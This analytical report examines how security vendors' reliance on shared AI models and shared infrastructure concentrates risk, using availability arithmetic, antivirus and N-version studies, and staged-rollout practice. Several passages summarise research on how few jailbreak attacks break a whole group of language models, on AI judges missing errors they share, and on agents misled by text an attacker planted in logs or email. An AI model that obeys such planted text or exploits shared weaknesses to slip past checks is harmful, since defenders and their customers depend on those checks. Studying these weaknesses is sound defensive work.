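The AI suppliers have published much of the remaining information. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes how 16 security companies use or are testing its models. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) names six companies that are building Opus 4.7 into their tools, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and TrendAI (Trend Micro's enterprise business).

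| Vendor | Use of OpenAI's models | Use of Anthropic's models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Security Copilot | Security tools | Its own, built on OpenAI's |
| CrowdStrike | Several parts of Falcon | Finding flaws in customers' software | Nvidia's Nemotron, SafeMind |
| SentinelOne | Purple AI | Purple AI | Its own Ultraviolet |
| Palo Alto Networks | Finding customers' exposed systems | Finding customers' hidden flaws | Not given |
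| TrendAI | Turning newly published flaws into protections | Research on software flaws | Not given |
| Sophos | Investigating threats for customers | Checking its own code | Not given |
| Zscaler | Mapping risk on endpoints | Not given | Not given |

The first five vendors all use both suppliers, so a customer could switch from one to another and still depend on the same two AI companies. Anthropic's *How our partners are putting Opus to work for cybersecurity* (2026) describes services from competitors such as Wiz, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and says they all run on "the same underlying Opus capability".

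How much an outage matters depends on the task. Purple AI, Security Copilot and Sophos's threat investigations deal with current alerts, so an outage would affect them within minutes. Elastic and Proofpoint, two other companies on OpenAI's list, also use its models to sort or investigate alerts. Palo Alto Networks' and TrendAI's services look for weaknesses before an attack, and that work could usually wait until the next day.

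OpenAI and Anthropic are advertising their models when they describe the security products that use them. The companies don't say how much of each product depends on the model or what the product does when the model is unavailable, which are the facts a buyer would most need.

### Using a model to find flaws

A vendor can also use a foundation model in its own engineering without running any product on it. Peterson explains in *Sophos joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that Sophos uses Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its own code, while OpenAI's models help its analysts investigate threats to customers. If Sophos lost Mythos 5, its engineers might find some flaws later, but losing OpenAI's models would immediately leave its analysts with more to do by hand.

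Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic announced it on 7 April with 11 partners, gave them an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

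OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives verified defenders models with stronger security abilities, such as GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participants on 16 April. Zscaler (2026) said it would use GPT-5.4-Cyber mainly to check its own code, though participants can also use the models for other purposes.

Three large security vendors, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's April lists. Sophos later joined both Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak partner programme, which lets vendors put OpenAI's security models into their products and services. Microsoft was only on Anthropic's April list, and Zscaler and Cloudflare were only on OpenAI's. There may be more overlap, because Anthropic has not published its expanded list. SecurityWeek cites a Financial Times report that Okta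 is on it.

The June suspension interrupted this kind of work. Glasswing members who had Mythos 5 lost it for at least two weeks, and those outside the first group of US organisations waited longer. The delay mattered if the model was finding flaws that people would have missed. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security practitioners, reports that with Mythos, Palo Alto Networks found seven times its usual monthly number of flaws in its products. But the sensors on customers' machines didn't need Mythos 5 to keep running.

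Checking everyone's code with one model carries a slower risk. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of flaw, flaws of that kind could survive in several competing products. Vendors that belong to both programmes have some protection, since they can check the same code with models from two companies.

### How an outside model affects downtime

A product that needs both its own cloud and an outside model works only when both are up. If they fail independently, the chance that the product is up is the two availabilities multiplied together. Suppose the vendor's cloud is up 99.9% of the time and the model 99.5%:

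0.999 × 0.995 = 0.994

The product is then up 99.4% of the time instead of 99.9%, which raises its expected downtime from 9 hours a year to 53.

A fallback model removes most of the extra downtime. If the fallback is also up 99.5% of the time and fails independently, both models are down together only 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025% of the time, so the product's availability is

0.999 × (1 − 0.000025) = 0.99897

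The effect on two rival vendors is larger still. Suppose their clouds fail independently but they use the same model, and then the same pair of models:

| Each vendor depends on | One vendor's downtime per year | Time both are down together |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cloud only | 8.8 hours | 32 seconds |
| Its cloud and one shared model | 52.5 hours | 43.8 hours |
| Its cloud and either of two independent models | 9.0 hours | 14 minutes |
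| The same, but a fifth of each model's downtime hits both models | 17.7 hours | 8.9 hours |

A customer of both vendors would almost never lose both agents at once if neither vendor relied on an outside model. When the vendors share a model, most of each vendor's downtime coincides with the other's. A fallback model nearly solves the problem if the two models fail independently, but helps much less if they don't.

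A security vendor's main and fallback AI models might fail together even if they come from different suppliers, because both may run in the same company's cloud. SentinelOne uses Amazon Web Services to store data and host language models, and an Amazon outage in October 2025 interrupted SentinelOne's service. A government could also restrict both models at once. DW reports that OpenAI was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners around the time of the Fable suspension. If a single order covered both suppliers' newest models, a fallback that relied on them would not work.

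The illustrative 99.5% figure allows for about 44 hours of ordinary outages a year. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days, or more than 430 hours. A product that couldn't run without it would have been down for about as long as the 99.5% figure allows in ten years.

### Switching models

Vendors reply that they can change models. SentinelOne said in 2024 that it would let customers choose the model behind Purple AI through Amazon's Bedrock service. CrowdStrike's *Deploying the Droids* argues that using different models for different tasks limits the effect of an unexpected change in any one model. It adds that a separate agent checks answers before customers see them. CrowdStrike is promoting its own design, but the argument is sound as long as no essential task depends on a single model.

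CrowdStrike has changed its mix of AI models over the years. In 2024 its Charlotte AI sent data to models from Mistral, Meta and Anthropic, according to AWS. Later it also used Nvidia's Nemotron models, and in September 2026 it announced a deeper integration with OpenAI. This history shows that a vendor can change models over months, with time to test each one, but not that it can do so at short notice.

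Security vendors may find it difficult to switch AI models in an emergency. They tune their instructions and thresholds to a particular model, so a replacement may close alerts that the original would have left open. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check validation rules, promises to customers and limits on data handling before they reroute work. Terms can differ even between models from the same supplier. Anthropic required customers who used Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, which a hospital or bank might not accept.

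A vendor may also need the fallback supplier's permission for security work. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that block requests suggesting dangerous hacking, and invited organisations with legitimate security work to apply for an exemption. If a vendor waited for an emergency to apply, its fallback could block requests to analyse malware. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded this scheme into three tiers of access, which should make approval easier to get in advance.

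Vendors can reduce their dependence further by running models of their own, as SentinelOne does with Ultraviolet and CrowdStrike with SafeMind. An outside supplier can't switch off these models the way it can switch off one it hosts. The models still need a working cloud, and it is unclear whether they could take over every task that vendors now give to Claude or GPT.

### What keeps working without a language model

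Vendors can also point out that the rules and small classifiers on each laptop still block malware if Claude or GPT is down. CrowdStrike is adding to what the laptop can do alone. Version 8.10 of its sensor includes an on-device AI model, according to Futurum Group's *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution*.

This makes losing a foundation model much less dangerous than losing the sensor. In most products, the immediate effect would be a longer queue of alerts for analysts. Suppose a company receives 1,000 alerts a day, spread evenly, and its agent closes 900 of them. During a ten-hour outage, about 417 alerts would arrive, and analysts would have to handle all of them instead of the usual 42.

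The agent can clear the queue when the model is back online, but that may be too late, since the average intruder reaches a second target in 29 minutes. The sensor will still have blocked anything it identified as malicious, but the queued alerts include ambiguous cases.

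## Whether different detectors miss different attacks

A second security product often catches attacks that the first one misses, but less often than their individual miss rates would suggest, because attacks that get past one detector tend to get past others. *CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008) ran recent malware through ten antivirus engines and found that a second engine caught about half of what the first had missed.

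Those engines date from 2007 and relied mostly on signatures. The newer evidence comes from language models that answered exam questions, traded simulated shares or refused harmful requests. It suggests that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, but none of those tasks is threat detection.

### The chance that both detectors miss

Suppose one detector misses a share m₁ of attacks and another misses a share m₂. If their misses are independent, the share of attacks that both miss is m₁m₂. Otherwise, to calculate that share you also need φ (phi), the correlation between their misses, which works like the correlation between vendors' failures discussed earlier.

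φ is the excess of joint misses over m₁m₂, divided by the two standard deviations multiplied together. A yes-or-no event with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1−m)), so rearranging the definition gives:

both miss = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1−m₁)m₂(1−m₂))

If each detector misses 5% of attacks, this comes to 0.25% + φ × 4.75%:

| φ | Both miss | Share of the first detector's misses that the second catches |
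|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 1.68% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 2.15% | 57% |
| 0.8 | 4.05% | 19% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

At φ = 0.4, both detectors miss the same attack almost nine times as often as independent detectors would. Adding the second detector still more than halves the number of attacks that get through.

The formula applies both to one enterprise with two products and to two enterprises with one product each. At φ = 0.4, a hospital that runs both products and acts on either one's alarm misses 2.15% of attacks. If two hospitals run one product each, each hospital misses 5% of attacks, and both would miss 2.15%.

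φ can be misleading when one detector is much weaker than the other. If one misses 5% of attacks and the other misses 20%, φ can't exceed 0.46. At that value, the weaker detector misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds nothing. A buyer would learn more from the share of the first product's misses that the second one catches.

### Programs that failed on the same tests

The assumption that separately built software fails independently predates most security products. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes.

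*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports a 1984 test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

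Six of the programs never failed, and the others each passed more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Knight and Leveson's statistics imply that this would have happened only about 126 times if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

How much a second program helped depended on which one it was. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from the University of California, Irvine failed all of those too, so it would have been useless as a backup for the first. Another Irvine program failed 260 tests, but none that any Virginia program also failed. Someone who knew only that different people had written the programs couldn't have told which pairs would fail together.

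The students seem to have made similar mistakes because some parts of the problem were harder than others. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can fail when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not apply to other programs. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it never works. Other kinds of software may fail together less often. Baudry and Monperrus cite research in which different database and web servers had very few failures in common.

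Language models have since made it easy to write extra versions of a program, and people are experimenting with the idea again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). A security vendor could have a model write five versions of a detector in an afternoon. But if the same model writes all five, they may well share the same mistake.

### Combining antivirus engines

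Oberheide and colleagues tested ten antivirus engines on 7,220 malware samples collected over the year to November 2007. They updated every engine's signatures the day after collection ended, then averaged the results over every combination of engines.

The table shows the share of samples missed. The figures for independent engines come from multiplying the individual engines' miss rates:

| Age of the malware | One engine | Two engines, if independent | Two engines, actual | Ten engines, actual |
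|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under three months | 26.1% | 6.7% | 12.3% | 3.3% |
| Under one month | 36.9% | 13.3% | 19.0% | 5.0% |
| Under one week | 40.4% | 16.1% | 22.4% | 5.6% |

In all three rows, φ is about 0.3, the value assumed in the earlier examples of how far failures vary from year to year. The match gives some support for using 0.3 for missed malware, but not for crashes or outages, which have different causes.

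The independence assumption becomes much less accurate as the number of engines grows. If ten engines missed samples independently, all ten would have missed about one in 18,000 of the newest samples, but all ten actually missed about one in 18. Some samples were evidently hard for every engine, so adding engines did little to catch them. For malware less than a week old, the second engine reduced the miss rate by 18 percentage points and the tenth by 0.4.

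Choosing good engines was also more useful than adding more of them. The best single engine detected 78.6% of the newest samples, whereas the worst group of three detected 69.1%. The best group of three detected 93.6%, almost as many as all ten together.

Some of these misses were temporary. Oberheide and colleagues found that an engine took 48 days on average to detect a new threat. Even if two vendors eventually detect everything, a company that uses both has to wait only for the faster one.

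For *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (2009), Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues collected 1,599 malware samples in 2008 from honeypots, which are systems set up to attract attacks. They sent the samples to 32 antivirus engines through VirusTotal every day for at least 30 days. The hardest sample to detect got past 21 engines at least once, but no sample got past all 32.

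Engines sometimes stopped detecting malware they had previously caught, and one did this with 586 samples. Gashi and colleagues suggest that vendors may have deleted signatures that caused false alarms. In one example, two engines usually caught a sample but each missed it on several days. Both missed it on only one of those days. A second product can therefore catch malware that the first misses because of a faulty update, as long as the second vendor doesn't make the same mistake at the same time.

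In a later study, *Diversity for Security*, the same researchers (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) left out the six worst engines and tried every combination of the other 26. No single engine caught every sample every day, but 80 of the 325 possible pairs and just over half of the groups of three did. This is the most encouraging result for buyers in the older research.

Even so, the engines' misses weren't independent. Some groups of 14 engines all missed the same sample on the same day. Also, 131 pairs of engines had a joint miss rate between 0.1% and 1%, while independent misses would allow at most 45 pairs to reach 0.1%. Only ten of the 26 engines missed more than 1% of samples and none missed more than 10%, so if misses were independent, both engines in such a pair would have to be among those ten.

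The study may also have overstated the protection against an attacker who keeps new malware private. VirusTotal shared poorly detected samples with all the vendors, so submitting them helped the engines catch up. Many of the samples were probably close variants of one another. Bishop and colleagues also tested only signature engines, without the behavioural detection that full products included.

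Exchanging samples and labels can make vendors' detectors more alike. In a 2010 experiment by Kaspersky, other companies repeated its false labels. A customer who bought from two of those companies would have received the same false labels from both. Machine learning doesn't automatically solve this problem. In *EMBER2024*, a newly trained classifier also did badly on the files that commercial products had missed.

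### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models from one leaderboard on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

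The 60% figure measures how often models give the same answer when both are wrong, whereas φ depends on how often they are wrong on the same question. The difference matters in security because a detector can miss an attack only by classifying it as harmless, so two detectors that miss the same attack always agree.

Another experiment by Kim and colleagues is a closer match. They simulated employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been random. Some of those applicants may simply have been unsuitable, so the models' agreement may not all have been error. But the employers' decisions clearly weren't independent.

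Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to judge other models' answers overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers correct when it would have made the same mistake. Security vendors that use one AI agent to check another's verdicts could face this problem. If both agents wrongly classify an alert as harmless, the check will make the verdict look more reliable than it is.

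Different company names on two models are only weak evidence that the models are independent. A Google model and a model from the AI company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A buyer comparing security products would be unlikely to discover a connection like that.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even stronger average correlation, 0.77, between the errors older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made when forecasting 568 events. But the method pushes this number up, because it measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any particular misconception. The 0.77 therefore shouldn't be used in the joint-miss formula.

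### Better models may be more alike

More capable models may behave more alike, even when they come from different companies. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (September 2026), Ross, So and colleagues gave seven language models 64 simulated trading decisions. They removed the part of each decision that responded correctly to the gap between a share's price and its true value, then compared what was left across the models.

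Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike. Coming from the same company made no statistically significant difference, but the seven models formed only 21 pairs, and probably just three of those shared a company, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The leftover behaviour wasn't necessarily wrong, since it included reasonable responses to other information.

The results of Kim and colleagues' larger study are more mixed. On the leaderboard with 71 models, accuracy predicted shared errors better than company did. On the leaderboard with 349 models, coming from the same company was associated with a bigger increase in agreement than a typical difference in one model's accuracy was. Both effects seem to be real, and their relative size depends on the models and the task.

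If the pattern holds for security agents, rival vendors that upgrade to the best available models could each make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain. The net effect could still be good. Suppose two agents that each miss 10% of attacks, with φ = 0.2, are replaced by two that each miss 4%, with φ = 0.5. The share of attacks that both miss falls from 2.8% to 2.1%, but a buyer who assumed φ had stayed at 0.2 would expect 0.9%.

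Ross and colleagues also tested what happens when every agent reads the same false information. They ran simulated markets with three models, one at a time, and gave the agents false commentary that a share was worth less than it appeared. In markets made up entirely of these agents, prices were five to seven times further from the true value than in markets with only random traders. In security, two vendors' agents may both read a log or email that an attacker has written, and having two vendors won't help if the text misleads both.

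### How many attacks it takes to break a group of models

A correlation describes two models at a time, but an attacker who wants to break many models cares more about how many different attacks that will take. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, October 2026) turns that number into a measure.

Systemic adversarial robustness is the smallest number of attacks that together break a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the number of models in the group. Suppose the target is to break all eight models in a group. If one attack breaks five, another breaks two more and a third breaks the last, and no two attacks can break all eight, the score is 3/8. If a single attack could break all eight, the score would be 1/8. The highest score, 1, means either that every model needs its own attack or that no set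 of attacks reaches the target.

The researchers first tried this on programs that recognise handwritten digits. They built three groups of 20, each with an average accuracy between 98% and 99.2%. The programs in the least varied group differed only in their random starting values, while those in the most varied group also differed in design and training. The most varied group was clearly harder to break under the tightest limit on how far attackers could alter an image. So 20 separately trained programs can still have much the same weaknesses if their designs are too similar.

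The main experiments used language models. Developers often train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, known as a teacher, because this is a cheap way to improve it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimated how many attacks it took to break every model in a group before and after the models learned from the same teachers:

| Training | Group of eight models | Group of six models |
|---|---|---|
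| Original models | 5.4 attacks | 3.3 attacks |
| After learning from DeepSeek-R1 | 4.1 attacks | 3.1 attacks |
| After also learning from Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8 attacks | 1.7 attacks |

The eight models came from five developers. After training on the outputs of the same teacher models, they still had different names and designs, but an attacker needed about 30% fewer attacks to break them all.

Shared weaknesses may not explain the whole decline. The number of attacks needed to break the group can also fall because individual models become easier to break. In a separate experiment with ten smaller models, the group score fell by 15% while the models' individual resistance fell by 5.3%, which suggests shared weaknesses were at least part of the cause. The figures are estimates, because the search may not find the smallest set of attacks.

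These experiments measured whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, not whether models detect threats, and a model that is easy to talk into a harmful answer may still be good at recognising malware. But the results suggest how security products could become more alike without sharing a supplier. Even if two vendors ran their own models in their own clouds, one attack might be more likely to work on both if they had trained those models on the outputs of the same teacher model.

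### How much a second product adds

The antivirus results suggest a φ of about 0.3 as a starting point. If two products each miss 5% of attacks, about 1.7% would then get past both. This is far less than 5%, but nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if the products' misses were independent.

The benefit also depends on acting whenever either product raises an alarm. If the company waits for both to agree, it misses every attack that either product misses, which comes to 8.3%. Waiting would reduce false alarms, but the company would miss more attacks than it would with one product alone.

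Attackers who test their malware in advance further reduce the benefit of a second product. If an attacker kept making new versions of a file, each with the average chance of getting past the detectors, it would take about 20 versions on average to get past one product and 60 to get past both. It would take 400 to get past both if the products were independent. A person might give up before 60, but the AI agents that Sophos found in May developed more than 70 evasion techniques.

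φ for missed attacks says little about other failures. Two products that miss much of the same malware may still have separate update channels and clouds, so a faulty file at one vendor would leave the other's sensor working. A second product could therefore be worth more as protection against a vendor's own failure than as a second opinion on malware.

For current AI-based products, φ could be lower than 0.3 because vendors collect different telemetry and monitor behaviour as well as files. It could also be higher, because many vendors train on the same public samples and use the same foundation models. None of the studies above measured φ between the complete products that enterprises now buy.

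Measuring whether detectors miss different attacks would require running the same attacks against several products and recording which attacks each one missed. MITRE's tests are well suited to this, but they would have to be hard enough that products miss some attacks. CrowdStrike says its product detected everything in the 2025 tests. If so, it had no misses to compare with a rival's.

The test would also need to include many attacks. If two products each miss 5% of 100 attacks, the expected number that both miss is 0.25 when φ = 0 and 2.15 when φ = 0.4, so chance could easily hide the difference. With 1,000 attacks, the expected numbers are 2.5 and 21.5, which would be much easier to tell apart.

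Agents that judge alerts need even larger tests, because the best ones make few mistakes. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5 made two mistakes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made four, which is too few to show reliably whether the models tend to fail on the same alerts.

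## Limiting how far one failure spreads

In July 2024, a faulty file from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million machines because the company sent it to every customer at once. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1% of those machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. Staged rollouts are probably the cheapest way to limit a shared failure, but they work only when the fault shows up early. Other failures need other measures, such as running less security software in the kernel, using a second vendor or restricting what AI may do without approval.

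### Rings, health checks and reversal

Microsoft calls each stage of a rollout a ring. Ring 0 is the team that built the software, and each later ring covers more users. A new version stays in a ring for several busy periods, such as workdays, before it moves on.

Microsoft releases Defender's monthly updates in stages. According to its *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment*, the updates go first to Microsoft's own staff, who have millions of devices. Engineers check for crashes, slow performance and false alarms before widening the release, and can send out the old version again if they find a problem.

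A crashed machine can't report its crash, so a good health check also counts machines that received the update and then stopped reporting. In the July 2024 outage, about 109,000 machines crashed each minute. If the first release ring had held 1% of those machines, about 1,090 would have crashed each minute, and a check that halted the release after ten minutes would have kept the total to about 11,000.

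Automatic reversal is less dependable than halting a release, because the machine has to run long enough to receive the old version. Many of the machines that crashed in July 2024 didn't run that long. Microsoft also advises caution when reversing an update across a large group of devices.

The first ring must resemble the customers who get the update later. CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* quotes David Weston, who led operating system security at Microsoft, as calling safe deployment "the most important thing you can do", whether or not a product runs in the kernel. He says each ring needs a proper mix of locations and hardware. McAfee's faulty 2010 file mainly harmed one version of Windows XP, so a first ring without that version would have shown few problems.

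Choosing a ring by region can concentrate a failure in one place. Arctic Wolf's *Aurora Endpoint Security safe deployment practices* describes the vendor releasing software one region at a time, starting with the southeast of its Asia-Pacific area and ending with Japan. A bad update might then spare most of the world but hit many hospitals in one region that could otherwise have taken one another's patients. If the update went first to a random 1% of customers worldwide, more of the hospitals near an affected one would still be working.

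Releasing updates in stages does little against a vendor compromise like the one at SolarWinds, and an intruder who controlled the release system could skip the stages. Staging also can't contain an outage in a cloud that all customers already use.

### The cost of waiting

Vendors can't hold every update for days. Microsoft releases new detection content for Defender several times a day, and says it can't put this content through the monthly process. The content still goes to internal devices and early-access customers first, but the rollout is faster. Microsoft confines these updates to user mode to limit the damage from mistakes. The faulty Defender content of August 2026 fits this design, since it broke scans but left most computers running.

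Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how often updates are faulty. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 customers and an attack under way is breaching ten of them a day. Holding back the rule that stops it for one hour costs about 0.42 breaches. If a breach does as much harm as ten outages, that equals 4.2 outages. Trying the rule on 1% of customers first prevents 9,900 outages if the rule would have taken everyone down. The hour is therefore worth it if the chance of such a fault is above

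4.2 / 9,900 ≈ 1 in 2,400

For a vendor that sends three updates a day, this works out to about one worldwide outage every two years. Waiting a full day is worthwhile only if about one update in 100 would cause such an outage. So a short first stage is easy to justify but a long one isn't, at least for updates that respond to an attack already under way.

Most updates, including the two rules CrowdStrike sent in July 2024, are less urgent than that and can be released in stages. Even an emergency update should probably go to a small group of machines for some minutes first, because Cloudflare's outage of December 2025 and Defender's DigiCert false alarms both began with urgent changes. That is long enough to reveal a crash, though perhaps not a wrong verdict.

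Customers can add their own rollout stages. Microsoft suggests putting less valuable machines in the early stages. It also lets customers update critical servers less often, which leaves those servers running older protection.

### Moving security software out of the kernel

In November 2024 Microsoft announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative, a programme to prevent failures like CrowdStrike's and recover from them faster. Its most ambitious part is the Windows endpoint security platform, which lets security products observe and block activity without their own kernel driver.

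The platform is now available, but most of the products that will use it are still to come. Microsoft gives these dates:

| Expected | Products |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Bitdefender's free antivirus, Sophos Endpoint |
| January to March 2027 | CrowdStrike Falcon, ESET Endpoint Protection, Microsoft Defender (preview) |
| First half of 2027 | SentinelOne Singularity, Trellix EDRF, TrendAI Vision One |

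Cimpanu (2026) points out in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* that even these products will move only partly. CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" its kernel protection. The first release covers files, running programs, the registry (where Windows stores settings) and Object Manager, which handles internal Windows resources. It doesn't cover network traffic, which Sophos has used two kernel drivers to inspect, so Sophos may well keep those drivers.

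A security product that runs outside the kernel can still do a lot of harm with a bad rule. DbgMan (2026) reverse-engineered the new platform in *WESP* and found a Microsoft kernel driver that accepts rules from security products. Those rules can stop programs from starting, block registry changes and make file operations fail. If a vendor sent out a rule that matched the wrong programs, Windows could keep running while the customer's staff could not open anything they needed.

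Microsoft's driver is also a new shared component, so a fault in it could affect customers of every vendor on the platform, including those who bought from two vendors to avoid this kind of failure. One driver may be easier to test thoroughly than eight, and Microsoft wrote this one in Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors. Sharing a driver is probably worthwhile, but it replaces several smaller risks with a rarer and larger one.

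Some specialists worry that security products will offer weaker protection in user mode. Geller (2026) quotes Pavel Yosifovich, an expert on Windows, who said that a user-mode product detects a new program only after it starts, when a fast attack may already be over. The released platform partly addresses this, because its driver can block a program before it runs. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, added that malware in user mode has the same privileges as a security product there, which gives the malware a better chance of disabling the product. Tony Anscombe of ESET expects some functions to move to user mode and others to stay in the kernel for years.

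### Repairing machines that won't start

Microsoft released quick machine recovery in August 2025. If many machines fail to start, each one loads a small recovery system, contacts Microsoft, and downloads a fix through Windows Update. Had it existed in July 2024, it could have replaced much of the technicians' manual work and removed the queue for repairs that makes a shared failure so damaging.

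But Microsoft leaves the tool off by default on the Pro and Enterprise editions of Windows 11, so an administrator has to enable it before an outage. When Microsoft published *Preparing for what's next* (2025), the tool supported wired networks, and support for business wifi was due later. It would also have done little for the 40,000 servers that Delta's staff reset by hand, because it is a tool for Windows 11.

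A second tool, point-in-time restore, returns a PC to an earlier state. It began reaching general users in June 2026, according to *Fixing a broken Windows 11 PC just got easier* (Endicott, 2026). Like quick machine recovery, it repairs computers that a bad update has broken. Neither tool can recover data that an intruder copied while protection was down.

### Microsoft as competitor and rule-maker

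Since 1 April 2025, vendors have had to meet new requirements under the Microsoft Virus Initiative, Microsoft's programme for outside security vendors, to keep the right to sign antivirus drivers for Windows. These include releasing updates gradually, which was previously only good practice, and having tested plans for handling incidents. Weston said dozens of vendors had complied, while some were taking longer. Requiring gradual releases may have reduced the risk of another outage like the one in July 2024 more than the kernel work has so far.

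It also gives Microsoft power over its rivals. To join the programme, a vendor must sign a non-disclosure agreement and a licence, use Microsoft's code-signing service and pass an outside test every year, and Microsoft doesn't accept everyone. Microsoft also competes with these vendors through its own product, Defender. CRN's *Microsoft Says It Is ‘Committed To Ensuring A Level Playing Field’* gives IDC's 2024 market shares as 28.6% for Microsoft and, for its two nearest rivals, 16.8% for CrowdStrike and 6% for Broadcom.

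About twenty years ago, a rival antivirus maker protested when Microsoft restricted access to the kernel in Windows Vista. Stratechery quotes the rival's warning about a single approach to security: "when it fails, it fails for 97% of the world's desktops". TechRadar's *Microsoft blames EU rules for its inability to lock down Windows* reports that Microsoft agreed with the European Commission in 2009 to give security developers the same access to Windows that it has.

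Microsoft replies that the programme gives rivals early access and technical help. Cimpanu says Microsoft involved major vendors in the design partly to avoid accusations of favouring Defender. Microsoft still permits third-party kernel drivers, and Defender is due to adopt the new platform too. The arrangement looks reasonably fair today, but rivals depend on Microsoft to keep it fair, and the non-disclosure agreements make it hard for outsiders to judge.

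A measure meant to limit the damage from one vendor's failure could also weaken competition by leaving more customers with a single vendor. CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services Outside Windows* cites John Snyder, head of a firm that sells Microsoft services, who could see less need for other vendors' endpoint products if Microsoft's own became strong enough.

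### Three ways to use two vendors

A company can install both vendors' products on every machine, give each group of machines a different product, or use one vendor for endpoints and another for functions such as network or login monitoring. These designs contain different failures:

| Design | One vendor sends a faulty update | One product misses an attack | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on every machine | Every machine can crash | The other product may catch it | Two licences per machine, and conflicts |
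| One for each group | One group can crash | The attacker gets into that group | Two products to learn and configure |
| One for each function | Every endpoint can crash if the endpoint vendor is at fault | Network or login records may reveal it | Records are harder to combine |

Running both products on every machine catches more attacks but makes outages more likely. In the earlier example, adding a second product cut missed attacks from 5% to about 1.7%. Each machine then depends on two vendors, however, and if each vendor has a 2% chance of shipping a crash-causing update in a given year, the machine's chance of receiving one rises from 2% to about 4%.

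Two products can also interfere with each other. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) reports a warning from Raymond Chen, a long-serving Windows developer, that running several antivirus programs at once can slow a computer and cause complicated system faults. Each product adds code that an intruder can misuse. SC Media's *Researchers find way to weaponize Windows Defender’s own driver* (2026) describes how an intruder with administrator rights could use a Defender driver to delete security software, though no one had seen this in a real attack.

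Giving each group of machines its own product is the better protection against a faulty update, provided the groups can take over each other's work. An airline that uses one vendor for its check-in desks and another for its crew-scheduling servers can't fly normally if either vendor fails, so a stoppage is twice as likely as with a single vendor. If it instead uses the second vendor for half of the desks and the backup scheduling server, it can keep operating, though more slowly, when either vendor fails.

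This design gives an attacker two products to try. With the same miss rates and overlap, an attack launched at both groups gets into at least one of them 8.3% of the time, compared with 5% if the whole company used one product. That matters because an intruder who gets into one group can often move to the other.

Using separate vendors for separate functions helps most against a compromised vendor. FireEye found the SolarWinds intruders through a login alert that didn't come from SolarWinds. A company that splits functions this way buys each one only once, so the extra licence cost may be small, but its staff must piece together an attack from several sets of records. Cimpanu reports that a spy group spent at least five years inside Bulgarian government networks, which officials blamed on the fragmented networks and the lack of a single monitoring platform.

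### What the survey of two-vendor customers is worth

Palo Alto Networks promotes its endpoint product, Cortex XDR, as a second product alongside a customer's existing one. Its *Why Your EDR Strategy Needs a Backup Plan* (2026) presents a commissioned Omdia survey of 400 IT and security decision-makers. It reports that 85% of organisations are deliberately adding a second endpoint vendor, and that 92% say the benefits of using several outweigh the costs. People who have chosen to pay for two products have some reason to say the benefits are greater, and the vendor has a commercial interest in that answer.

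The survey puts the average annual cost of outages caused by vendors at $1.89 million, and Palo Alto Networks compares this with the price of extra licences. But a second vendor wouldn't save the whole sum. If a company splits its machines evenly between two vendors, each failure affects half as many machines, but there are about twice as many failures. The company saves money only because it can keep working on the unaffected half.

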